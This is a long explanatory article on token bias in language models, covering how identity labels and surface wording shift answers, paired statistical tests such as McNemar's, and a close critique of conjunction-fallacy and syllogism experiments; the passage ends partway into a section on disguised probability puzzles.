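# Token bias in language models: how identity labels and other surface cues change answers

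## What token bias means and how it is measured

Token bias is a predictable shift in a language model's answers when someone changes words that are irrelevant to the task. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Such a model might solve a well-known puzzle about racing horses but fail when the horses become bunnies, even though the logic is the same. The changed words can also state an identity. For example, adding "You are a woman" before an arithmetic problem should not change the model's answer.

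Researchers look for these shifts, which are much easier to detect than to explain, for two main reasons. First, a model that depends on familiar wording may fail on new problems after its test scores have led people to trust it. Second, people now use models to grade essays, screen job candidates and answer medical questions, so answers that change with someone's gender or race could amount to unequal treatment.

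### Tokens, prompts and personas

Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes text. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token may be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens of English are about 75 words. A capital letter or a space before a word can change how the word is split into tokens, so the model may receive "red" and "Red" as different tokens.

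During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text, mostly from the internet. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to give the correct token a higher probability. To produce an answer, the software samples a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that this training affects even tasks that have nothing to do with guessing words. They had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher, for which a fixed procedure gives the one right answer. The model's accuracy was 51% when the hidden sentence was a probable piece of English and 13% when it was improbable. They claim only that some inputs are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs cannot handle the harder ones. They also leave out the later stage of training in which companies teach models to follow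 instructions. The result gives reason to expect that wording will matter, but it does not identify the cause of any particular shift.

A prompt is the text that a model receives. Application developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before anything the user types. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, recommends using the system prompt to give the model a role, such as a coding assistant specializing in Python, and says that even one sentence makes a difference. A persona is an identity that the prompt tells the model to take on. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, separates demographic personas, which represent a segment of the population, from those that copy a known character and those that draw on one individual's data. The instruction "You are a woman" assigns a demographic persona with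 no other detail.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In older experiments, researchers elicited it with a phrase in the prompt such as "Let us think step by step". Newer models often do it without being prompted. OpenAI describes reasoning tokens that its models generate before the visible answer, and Anthropic describes models that adjust how much they think to the difficulty of the query. A model can use a chain of thought to reduce a puzzle to its logic or to elaborate on a persona, so findings from models that answer immediately may not apply to models that reason first.

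### The definition and the principle behind it

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term in its present sense. It defines a model as token-biased if an experimenter can systematically reword a reasoning task without changing its logic and "predict the direction of the shift" in the model's answers. A model whose answers change at random when a task is reworded is unreliable, but not token-biased.

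One of their test cases is a puzzle about finding the fastest three of twenty-five horses in as few races as possible, when at most five can race at a time and nobody has a stopwatch. Replacing "horses" with "bunnies" fits the definition well. Some of their versions also change the numbers, for example to thirty-six animals racing six at a time. Those fit less well because the arithmetic changes along with the words.

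The definition rests on the principle of invariance, which Jiang and colleagues take from research on human decisions. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in their 1986 paper *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, wrote that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They considered this so basic that theories of rational choice usually assume it without stating it, but they also showed that people violate it. In one study, respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer on the basis of identical statistics. The share who preferred radiation was 18% when the figures counted survivors and 44% when they counted deaths. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients. A violation of invariance alone therefore does not show that a model works differently from a person.

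Jiang and colleagues extend the principle from preferences to correct answers, so that a capable reasoner should reach the same conclusion however the task is framed. This seems reasonable for logic and arithmetic, where only one answer is right, but less so where the wording carries information. Tversky and Kahneman counted two descriptions as the same problem only if the decision maker, on reflection, would agree that they were. People may disagree about whether adding a person's gender to a question about salary or medicine changes the problem.

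*Principled Personas* (2025) defines relevance task by task. A persona called Gustavo is irrelevant to a mathematics problem and should not affect accuracy on it. The personas "expert in math" and "uneducated person" are relevant, so a drop in accuracy under "uneducated person" would not count as a failure. The paper measures robustness by the worst score among a group of irrelevant personas, which should be zero if none of them has an effect. With a finite set of questions, however, the worst of many noisy scores tends to fall below zero even when no persona has an effect, so a small negative value means little without a comparison to repeated runs.

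The phrase "token bias" also has a narrower and slightly older use. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use it for a model's prior preference for certain option letters in multiple-choice tests. They drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and arranged them so that each letter was correct equally often. Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Because A always comes first in an ordinary test, this could reflect a preference for the letter or for the first position. To distinguish the two, they shuffled the letters in one run, so that B might label any position, and in another removed the letters and had the model give the option itself. They then measured how unevenly the model found the right answers across the options. For gpt-3.5-turbo the unevenness was 5.5 in the normal format, 5.1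 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of the effect came from the letters. Several other models still showed a preference for position.

For most models, they read off the probability of each letter as the next token. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared that measure with the answers that instruction-trained models write out in full, and concluded that these models choose more robustly than the letter probabilities had implied. Both senses of "token bias" are still in use, but the wider one is what matters for puzzles and identities. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), for example, uses the term to describe models doing better on famous probability paradoxes than on disguised versions.

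### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

The basic way to measure token bias is to compare matched pairs, which are two versions of one problem that differ only in the words being tested. Problems vary a great deal in difficulty, and comparing each one with its own altered version removes that variation. For much the same reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question.

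A paired test isolates the effect of a token only if the two prompts otherwise match. The best-known test by Jiang and colleagues replaces "Linda", the name in a famous puzzle, with "Bob" in a worked example, but the sample "Bob" text also has a different life story and lists the options in the opposite order.

Scoring both versions of every problem gives four counts. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs, in the notation that Jiang and colleagues use:

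| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | n11 = 70 | n12 = 12 |
| Original wrong | n21 = 3 | n22 = 15 |

The model's accuracy is 82% on the originals and 73% on the altered versions. The 85 pairs with the same result on both sides contribute nothing to that gap. All of it comes from the 15 discordant pairs, in which the model got one version right and the other wrong. If the changed words made no difference, a discordant pair would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a fair coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the split departs from even:

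z = (n21 − n12) / √(n21 + n12) = (3 − 12) / √15 = −2.32

The minus sign means the altered versions did worse. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) subtracts in the other order, which only flips the sign. If the words made no difference, z would fall beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, so this result is statistically significant by the usual convention.

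That calculation uses an approximation that is less accurate when there are few discordant pairs. The exact test treats each discordant pair as a fair coin flip. The probability of three or fewer heads in fifteen flips is 576/32,768, or about 0.018, and doubling it to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.035. Jiang and colleagues usually predict a direction and count only that side, which is reasonable if they chose it before seeing the results.

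Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test is too conservative. Across 9,595 scenarios with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, they calculated actual rates of at most 3.7%, so the test misses real effects that a better test would detect. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. In the example, this gives a p-value of 0.021.

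A small p-value doesn't show how large the accuracy gap is. Twelve discordant pairs in one direction and three in the other give the same z whether the total is 100 pairs or 10,000, but the gap is nine percentage points in the first case and less than a tenth of a point in the second. When a model is nearly always right, there may be too few discordant pairs for any test to be useful. In one condition of the 2024 study, GPT-4o produced only one discordant pair out of 400.

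Jiang and colleagues describe the null hypothesis, that both kinds of discordant pair are equally likely, as the hypothesis that the model is a genuine reasoner. This is too strong, because a model that guessed at random on every question would also satisfy the null hypothesis. Failing to reject it is therefore no evidence of reasoning, though rejecting it is evidence that the wording affects the model's answers.

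A model may also answer the same prompt differently on two runs. This random variation adds discordant pairs equally in both directions, which hides a real shift more often than it creates a false one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends drawing several answers to each question to reduce the noise. Another safeguard, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), is to run the whole comparison on two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. The paper also treats all paraphrases of one question as a single unit, because they are not independent evidence.

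Finally, the test needs every answer to be right or wrong. If a model declines to answer under one persona (an abstention) and researchers score the refusal as an error, its measured accuracy falls even when its ability to solve the problem has not changed.

### Why many tests need a correction

Studies of token bias usually run more than one test. For a single hypothesis, Jiang and colleagues tried nine models with six styles of prompt, which makes 54 tests. At the 5% level, two or three of those would be significant on average even if wording never mattered. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) shows that with 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Identity experiments are especially prone to false positives because they test many combinations of label, model and subject. The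 persona with the most extreme result in a long list is also the most likely to owe its rank partly to chance.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it also discards many real effects. If the invented result above, with its p-value of 0.035, were one of 20 tests, its corrected p-value would be 0.70, which is far from significant.

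The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Jiang and colleagues use, has the looser aim of limiting the expected share of false positives among the results that a study reports as significant. *Bon-EV*, a paper on such procedures, describes the steps. A study sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no greater than (i/m) × 0.05, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. Jafari and Ansari-Pour apply both methods to the same ten p-values, the smallest four of which are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.006 and 0.03. Without correction, all four count as significant. Bonferroni keeps two. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps three, because the third p-value, 0.006, is below its threshold of 0.015 and the fourth, 0.03, is above its threshold of 0.020.

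A comparison of token bias between models also needs to account for the number of comparisons made and the fact that the models answered the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which model performs better hold up only when the analysis accounts for both.

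### Where an identity label can go

An identity label is a word or phrase that states gender, race, religion or another group membership. It can describe the model ("You are a woman"), the user ("I am a woman") or a third person in the task ("The patient is a woman"). *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides research on personas into role-playing, where the prompt assigns a persona to the model, and personalization, where the model adapts to the user's persona. A label on a third person, such as a job candidate or a patient, fits neither category.

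The sensible response to an identity label depends on whether it describes the model, the user or a third person. A label applied to the model is a vague instruction, which could be a request for a tone of voice, a set of opinions or a full imitation. A label applied to the user might justify explaining a sum differently, but not changing the answer. A label applied to a third person is one of the facts of the case, so a patient's sex can change the odds of a diagnosis, although the sex of the student asking about that patient cannot. A result about one kind of label is therefore weak evidence about the others.

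### What else could explain a shift

The name "token bias" suggests a cause, that the model matches surface wording to answers it met in training. Calling this cause "word-matching" distinguishes it from the shift in answers. If a puzzle about someone named Linda appears many times in the training text alongside its solution, the model may learn to give that solution when it sees the name, without working through the puzzle. Word-matching should also produce the memorized answer where it no longer applies, and *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* reports errors of that kind.

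An identity label can change a model's answer for reasons other than token bias. In role simulation, the model answers as it predicts the assigned person would, because the prompt told it to. A wrong answer may then faithfully imitate someone the model predicts would get the question wrong. In stereotype association, the model responds to the label's meaning through learned beliefs about the group, even without an instruction to play a part. The model may also be making sound use of relevant information, such as the patient's sex. Or the change may be prompt noise, the unsystematic variation that follows almost any rewording, or even rerunning the same prompt.

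These explanations make different predictions about what should happen when an experimenter changes the prompt further:

| Explanation | New words with the same meaning | Label moves from the model to the user or a third person | Where the shift should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching | Shift shrinks, unless the new words are just as familiar | Shift can remain, since the words are still present | Wording that is common in training text |
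| Role simulation | Shift remains | Shift shrinks or disappears | Questions that the assigned person would supposedly answer differently |
| Stereotype association | Shift remains | Shift can remain | Subjects that stereotypes link to the group |
| Sound use of information | Shift remains | Shift appears only where the fact bears on the answer | Cases where the fact matters most, with answers getting better |
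| Prompt noise | Shift changes size and direction erratically | Shift changes erratically | Nowhere in particular; a meaningless edit does as much |

No single column is enough to distinguish the explanations. Role simulation and stereotype association, for example, both predict that the effect will survive a change of words, so separating them requires changing who bears the label. More than one explanation can also be true at once, since a model playing a woman may draw on stereotypes to decide what a woman would say. The predictions also assume that the replacement words mean the same thing, which is hard to ensure because a first name can suggest age and class as well as gender. This is a problem for experiments that signal one identity by a label, a name and a description.

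Jiang and colleagues take a strong token bias as a sign that a model relies on superficial patterns. But they define token bias only by a model's inputs and outputs, so a model can show it without relying on such patterns. In several of their tests, the changed words affect answers through their meaning. One question about a future concert tour asks whether a flop on the first night is more likely than a flop on the first night followed by a million ticket sales. The original version names Taylor Swift, and the altered version names Lauren. A model that gets the Swift version wrong is probably drawing on what it has learned about her career, not just matching words. It is still making a reasoning error, because a flop can never be less likely than a flop followed by something else.

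Another test adds respectable sources such as Bloomberg and MIT to an invalid argument about roses and flowers. With no further instructions, GPT-4-turbo did worse on the altered version in 47 pairs and better in 2, while Claude 3 Sonnet did better in 49 and worse in none. The hypothesis for this test allowed a shift in either direction, which doesn't fit well with a definition that depends on predicting the direction. A further test counts improvement as token bias when the prompt names the fallacy or explains how to avoid it. But most teachers would expect a student to improve after such a hint, and a model has to use the hint's meaning correctly to improve.

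## The Linda problem with the names changed

Jiang and colleagues built most of their experiments around the Linda problem, one of the best-known puzzles in psychology. They tested nine models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, so the scores are out of date. Newer models seldom fail plain versions of the puzzle. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five recent models made the error on 0 to 10% of English items. However, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found that a specialized decision model got the original right in all 500 runs and an adapted version wrong in all 500. The 2024 experiments still deserve a close look because they are the main evidence for the claim that models of that period matched words instead of reasoning, and because several of the experiments changed much more than a word.

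### The conjunction fallacy in people

A conjunction is a statement that two things are both true. It can never be more probable than either of its parts:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The probability of A and B together can't exceed the probability of A, because P(B given A) is at most 1. If 5 out of every 100 women who fit some description are bank tellers, then at most 5 are both bank tellers and feminists. The conjunction fallacy is judging the conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

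Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, wrote the Linda problem to provoke this error. The reader learns that Linda is 31, single, bright and outspoken, and that as a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. The reader then decides whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Reversing the order of the options made no difference.

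Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people judging probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, so adding feminism to the description makes it fit her better but less likely to be true. Physicians made the same error in their own field. When they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% put a typical symptom combined with an unusual one above the unusual one alone. Training in statistics helped more than expertise in the subject. In one version of the Linda problem, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error.

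Some psychologists doubt that breaking the conjunction rule is always an error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" can also mean plausible or credible in everyday speech. The mathematical answer does not depend on Linda's description, so a reader who assumes the description matters will lean toward one of the everyday meanings. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word "probability" in the problem to an imaginary person with limited German. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

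The ambiguity of the word "probable" likely does not explain all of the errors. When Tversky and Kahneman dropped the word and asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56% still picked the conjunction. But the objection that the word is ambiguous also applies to language models, since they learn it from ordinary text.

### How the researchers made the test problems

A model may have memorized the Linda problem, so researchers need new versions. For *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), researchers planned to give ChatGPT the original but instead wrote a problem with the same structure, about a woman in a colorful coat who sits reading in a cafe. According to *Meaningless is better* (2024), which reused that problem, ChatGPT did not recognize the conjunction rule in it.

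Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in six templates to produce 100 new problems from each. One template imitates the Linda problem, with a short biography, an occupation and a hobby that suits the person. Three others start from an everyday story or a news report. The story's last sentence is one option, and GPT-4 extends it with "to", "because" or "so that" to make the other. In one example, a hungry woman finds her refrigerator empty, and the question is whether she is more likely to buy food or to buy food because she found nothing to eat at home. The longer option cannot be more likely, because she buys food in both. Of the remaining two templates, one describes a patient with one or two symptoms, and the other describes a celebrity who fails at first but may succeed in the end.

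The researchers also made 200 flawed syllogisms. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Theirs all follow the same pattern as "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly." The conclusion does not follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips.

Each model answered either directly or after being told to think step by step, with zero, one or three worked examples in the prompt. The table lists the six hypotheses and the number of tests in the appendix that were significant after correction.

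| Change to the prompt | Pairs | Predicted effect on accuracy | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible added detail becomes an irrelevant one | 400 | Better | 51 of 54 |
| The worked example about Linda becomes one about Bob | 500 | Worse | 16 of 18 |
| A celebrity becomes an unknown person | 100 | Better | 19 of 54 |
| "All" and "some" become synonyms | 200 | Worse | 23 of 54 |
| Reputable sources appear in the argument | 200 | Either | 36 of 54 (16 worse, 20 better) |
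| The prompt includes a hint | 800 | Better | 36 of 36 |

### Linda and Bob

In the Linda and Bob experiment, the test problem stays the same and only the worked example before it changes. Half of the prompts use the original Linda problem as the example, and the other half use a similar problem about Bob. For each model, the table below gives the number of pairs it got right only after the Linda example and the number it got right only after the Bob example.

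| Model | Direct answer: only Linda / only Bob | Chain of thought: only Linda / only Bob |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 110 / 13 | 109 / 12 |
| GPT-4o | 14 / 18 | 64 / 22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 / 73 | 151 / 72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 / 18 | 243 / 15 |
| Mistral Large | 286 / 18 | 275 / 34 |

When GPT-4-turbo answered directly, its accuracy was 19 percentage points lower with the name Bob than with Linda (z = −8.75). Mistral Large's accuracy fell by 54 points. The name change had no significant effect on GPT-4o when it answered directly (z = 0.71), but lowered its accuracy by 8 points when it used chain-of-thought reasoning.

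Jiang and colleagues attribute these large effects to the name "Linda", which appears often in discussions of the fallacy. But the Bob example changes more than the name. Bob is a 29-year-old environmentalist, and the options are that he works for a renewable energy company, or that he works for one and belongs to an environmental group. This is a weaker illustration of the fallacy because working in renewable energy suits Bob, whereas working as a bank teller does not suit Linda. The question about Bob also asks which option is more "possible", not more "probable".

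The order of the options may matter most. The correct answer comes first in the Linda example and second in the Bob example. The templates for the story and celebrity problems also put the single event, which is the correct answer, first, and the appendix mentions random ordering only for the medical problems. Unless the researchers' software shuffled the options later, the correct answer came first in most of the test problems. A model that copied the position of the correct answer from the example would then do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob one, whatever the names were. This is a serious possibility because Zheng and colleagues found that several models favored particular answer positions on multiple-choice tests.

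A clean test would change only the name. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) describes an informal attempt. The researchers renamed Linda "Marta", made her 33 and gave the problem to ChatGPT. The model apparently wasn't fooled, and they wondered whether it was reasoning or imitating people who know the answer. They did not consider this single exchange a serious test. They also changed the problem itself rather than a worked example, so the result cannot settle what happened with Bob.

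The 2024 experiment shows that the choice of worked example had a large effect on these models. Familiarity could still be part of the reason. A model that recognizes the whole Linda problem may connect it with the many explanations of the fallacy in its training text, and the example would then work like a hint. The model would be relying on familiar text, but the name would be only one of several possible triggers.

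### Plausible and irrelevant details

The biggest effects in the study came from changing the added detail in the longer option. In one example, Kai is a community leader who cares about preserving his Pacific Islander heritage. The longer option originally says that he works in law enforcement and takes part in cultural preservation groups, and the altered version replaces the groups with learning the ukulele. The right answer in both versions is the shorter option, which says only that he works in law enforcement.

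Without worked examples or chain of thought, GPT-4o got 5 of 400 pairs right only in the original version and 360 right only in the altered version, so it solved at most 40 of the original problems. Mistral Large's counts were 8 and 388, so it solved at most 12. The paper's text describes a decline in success when the details become irrelevant, but its table shows a steep rise. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step helped only a little, with counts of 3 and 281. With three worked examples, its counts fell to 0 and 1, and it was nearly perfect on both versions. Claude 3 Opus still had counts of 9 and 140 with three examples.

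A tendency to choose the more plausible story would explain this result without any attachment to particular words. A model with that tendency will pick the longer option when the added detail suits the person and the shorter one when the detail has no connection to them. It will therefore fail the original problems and pass the altered ones, as these models did. The 400 problems also involve hundreds of different details, from motives to medical symptoms, and their common feature is that they fit the story. Jiang and colleagues say that the irrelevant details made models less likely to be swayed by background information, and being swayed that way is a response to meaning.

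So the high scores on the altered problems are not evidence of good reasoning either. A model can reject the ukulele because it seems out of place, without applying the conjunction rule.

*Meaningless is better* offers some support for this explanation. It replaced the words likely to cause bias with meaningless identifiers, and the models' reasoning improved. However, an identifier removes the familiar word along with its meaning, so the improvement is also consistent with word-matching.

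It is not entirely clear which problems this test used. The appendix lists the stories and the medical cases but not the biographies, which would exclude problems like Kai's, the ones most similar to the Linda problem. But the same passage assigns the medical problems to the celebrity test, which must be a mistake, so the list may contain other errors.

### Celebrities and racehorses

The paper's main text says the researchers rejected every null hypothesis based on the celebrity results, but the appendix shows that they could reject only 19 of 54. Of those 19 rejections, 13 came from the 18 tests that used prompts without worked examples, and 6 came from the 36 tests that used prompts with one or three examples.

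Fame may still have had an effect. In 47 of the 54 tests, models did better when the celebrity was replaced by an unknown person, as predicted. There were only 100 pairs, and GPT-4o with worked examples produced at most six discordant pairs per test, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. Most likely, celebrity names misled models that were given no example, and the effect was much weaker otherwise.

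Changing the name also changes how plausible the longer option is, as in the question about Taylor Swift's tour. The celebrity test therefore nearly repeats the test with irrelevant details, except that the experimenters changed the person instead of the detail.

The same hypothesis covers the puzzle about twenty-five racehorses, on which GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse when the horses were changed to other animals. This puzzle involves no celebrity or life story, so it is a better candidate for actual word-matching. However, in the printed version the task is to find the fastest three horses, but the question is how many races it takes to find the top five. A model could lose marks by answering the wrong one.

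### Syllogisms, synonyms and sources

The first syllogism test replaced "All roses" with "Roses" and "some" with "a subset of". Jiang and colleagues expected this to hurt models that had learned to recognize the "all, some, some" pattern as a famous fallacy, and it did hurt several of them. Mistral Large, answering directly, got only the classic wording right in 48 pairs and only the synonym version right in none. For GPT-4-turbo with chain of thought, the counts were 60 and 3.

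Only 23 of the 54 null hypotheses were rejected, and three of the nine models showed no significant effect under any style of prompt, although the paper reports that most were rejected, with Llama 3 70B as the exception. Claude 3 Sonnet did better with the synonyms, getting 20 pairs right only with the synonyms and 1 right only with the classic wording. The test could not count this improvement as significant because it was designed to detect only a decline. For the models that got worse, the synonym swap is the study's best evidence of word-matching, since the new words mean nearly the same as the old ones.

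Even so, a design flaw affects all of the study's syllogism results. All 200 arguments are invalid, so the correct answer is always "no" and accuracy is simply the rate at which a model says "no". A change in accuracy may therefore reflect how readily the model agrees rather than how well it grasps logic. Llama 2 70B, given no worked examples, never changed its answer when the quantifiers changed, as one would expect from a model that gives every argument the same answer.

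This flaw helps explain why sources such as Bloomberg and MIT hurt GPT-4-turbo but helped Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o also did much worse, with counts of 63 and 2, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B did better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models trust the respectable names and overlook the fallacy. That would explain why GPT-4o became more likely to say "yes", but not why Claude 3 Sonnet became more likely to say "no". Apart from the change in names, the altered arguments are also longer and read like news reports.

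A comparison in the appendix avoids that difficulty. Both versions cite sources and differ only in the sources' reputation. One cites Bloomberg and MIT, and the other cites the "Daily Rumor" and an anonymous blog post. Models did significantly better with the disreputable sources in 25 of 54 tests and significantly worse in none. The effect went the same way across models, which suggests that they were responding to what the names imply about trustworthiness. A source's reputation can reasonably affect whether someone believes a premise, but the models went wrong in judging whether the conclusion follows, which doesn't depend on reputation.

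### Hints

Every model improved when the prompt included a hint, but on the conjunction problems, the stronger of the two kinds of hint gives away the answer. It explains the fallacy at length and then tells the model to choose the option with a single event every time, so improvement with this hint is weak evidence of better reasoning.

The weak hint only labels the question a "Linda Problem" about the conjunction fallacy. (The version for syllogisms wrongly uses the "Linda Problem" label too.) Out of 800 pairs, GPT-4-turbo got 386 right only with the weak hint and 8 right only without it. The model evidently could apply the rule but often did not without the hint. Tversky and Kahneman noticed something similar in their students, who generally accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract but did not treat it as decisive when they read about Linda. The hint also resolves the ambiguity that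 Hertwig and Gigerenzer describe, because it makes clear that the question is about mathematical probability.

### The same errors in people and models

Psychologists call it a content effect when the subject matter of a problem influences judgments that should depend only on its logic. In a classic experiment on syllogisms, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models have the same tendency. Jiang and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt that models reason, though Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues drew a quite different conclusion.

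Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to both people and models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. The syllogisms included valid and invalid arguments, with believable and unbelievable conclusions. People and all the models were more accurate when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid one had an unbelievable conclusion. Syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among problems of the same type. Content had no significant effect on either group's accuracy on much easier inferences, such as working out which of two things is smaller after being told which is bigger.

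They suggest two possible origins. Models may copy human mistakes from their training text, or people and models may both learn to rely on content, which usually helps because most of what they encounter is true and believable.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used a similar balanced design with newer models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, when it answered directly and when it used chain of thought.

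| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% → 98.7% | 60.9% → 93.1% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% → 86.6% | 98.0% → 100% |

The model leans toward "valid" when the conclusion is true and toward "invalid" when it is false. A general habit of saying "yes" or "no" cannot produce this pattern, because the test includes valid arguments as well as invalid ones. On average, the gap between the easy and hard cases was 35 percentage points with direct answers and 10 with chain of thought. For Qwen3-14B, a model trained to reason at length, the gap fell from 21 points to 1.

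Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models, which represent text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers separately for the arguments that a model labeled valid and those it labeled invalid, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that stands for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, from statements that the model labeled true or false. The two directions had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two unrelated control concepts scored between −0.17 and 0.13 against validity. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's internal numbers changed its answers about validity. This is direct evidence that these models mix up "true" and "valid", and it makes the same kind of explanation more credible for the Linda-type problems, although the researchers did not test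 those.

### Political content

If believable conclusions sway a model, politically agreeable ones might too. Gubelmann and Karray (2025) tested this in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements* with mirrored pairs of arguments. In one argument, the premises are that Nikki Haley is a Republican, Kamala Harris is a Democrat and every Republican is a better politician than every Democrat. The conclusion is that Haley is a better politician than Harris. The other argument swaps the parties and the politicians. Both are valid, even though the premise about the parties is absurd. To make invalid versions, the researchers changed a word in that premise, so that every Republican is "taller" than every Democrat.

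They measure bias as a difference in acceptance rates. For each side, they subtract the number of valid arguments that a model wrongly rejected from the number of invalid ones that it wrongly accepted. Since both sides have the same number of valid arguments, the difference between the two results shows how much more often the model accepted one side's arguments. Across 16 model configurations, models accepted left-leaning arguments in English more often, by 6 percentage points with no worked examples, 3 points with eight and 4 points with thirty-two. GPT-4o showed almost no bias. In German, with Swiss parties and politicians, the models showed no clear lean.

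Inserting the irrelevant remark that the sun rises every day caused far more errors. Models given no worked examples recognized only about 20% of the valid arguments as valid, and giving them 32 examples raised this to about 60%. The remark favors neither party and is unrelated to the conclusion, so neither politics nor plausibility explains the errors. The models may have treated any irrelevant premise as a sign of a bad argument.

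Gubelmann and Karray also replaced the politicians with chess and poker players. Without worked examples, models favored the chess players by 7 points, slightly more than they had favored Democrats. With thirty-two examples, this preference almost vanished, while the political one persisted. A preference of a few points for one group is therefore weak evidence of political bias unless it holds up against a nonpolitical comparison like this one.

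### Whether inconsistency rules out reasoning

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and that people have to find the words worth changing by hand. The method also assumes that models follow instructions well. They warn that smaller models such as Llama 3 8B may fail for reasons unrelated to token bias, and give this as their reason for concentrating on the strongest models.

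Their best reply to the objections above is that the cause of the errors does not matter, because a model violates the principle of invariance whether it chooses the more plausible story or reacts to the name "Linda". They make a similar point about GPT-4o, which scored nearly perfectly when given three worked examples. They argue that its failures in other conditions are enough to show that it is not yet a genuine reasoner.

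This is a fair argument about reliability, since someone who depends on a model's answers has little reason to care whether a mistake came from a word or from its meaning. But the standard is too strict as a test of whether a system reasons at all, because most of Tversky and Kahneman's physicians would fail it. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, and sensitive to content, in people as well as in models.

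The cause matters for predicting the next failure. A model that depends on the name "Linda" should fail when the name changes, while one that prefers plausible stories should fail wherever the right answer makes a less plausible story. Jiang and colleagues also claim that models have improved on such tasks more because of token bias than because of any real advance in reasoning. None of their six experiments shows how much of an improvement comes from wording and how much from reasoning, and their largest effect is easier to explain by what the words mean.

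## Well-known probability puzzles in disguise

A preference for plausible stories could explain many errors on the Linda problem, but not errors on puzzles where no answer makes a better story than another. Many famous probability puzzles are of this kind. Researchers either disguise them, by giving the same logic a new story, or alter them, by keeping most of the wording but changing the logic so that the answer is different. A model that relies on familiar wording should do badly on disguised puzzles and give the original answer to altered ones. Only disguised puzzles test for token bias, since its definition requires the logic to stay the same. But altered puzzles reveal recall more directly, because a model that repeats the original answer gets them wrong.

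### Standard and counterintuitive exercises

In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (June 2026), three researchers at the University of Florence tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. They ran each model with and without chain of thought and posed every problem four times. The models averaged 0.96 on 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook, but only 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems, where the answer that first comes to mind tends to be wrong. ChatGPT 5.4 with chain of thought scored highest on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84. Chain of thought made little difference on the standard exercises but a much larger one on the counterintuitive problems.

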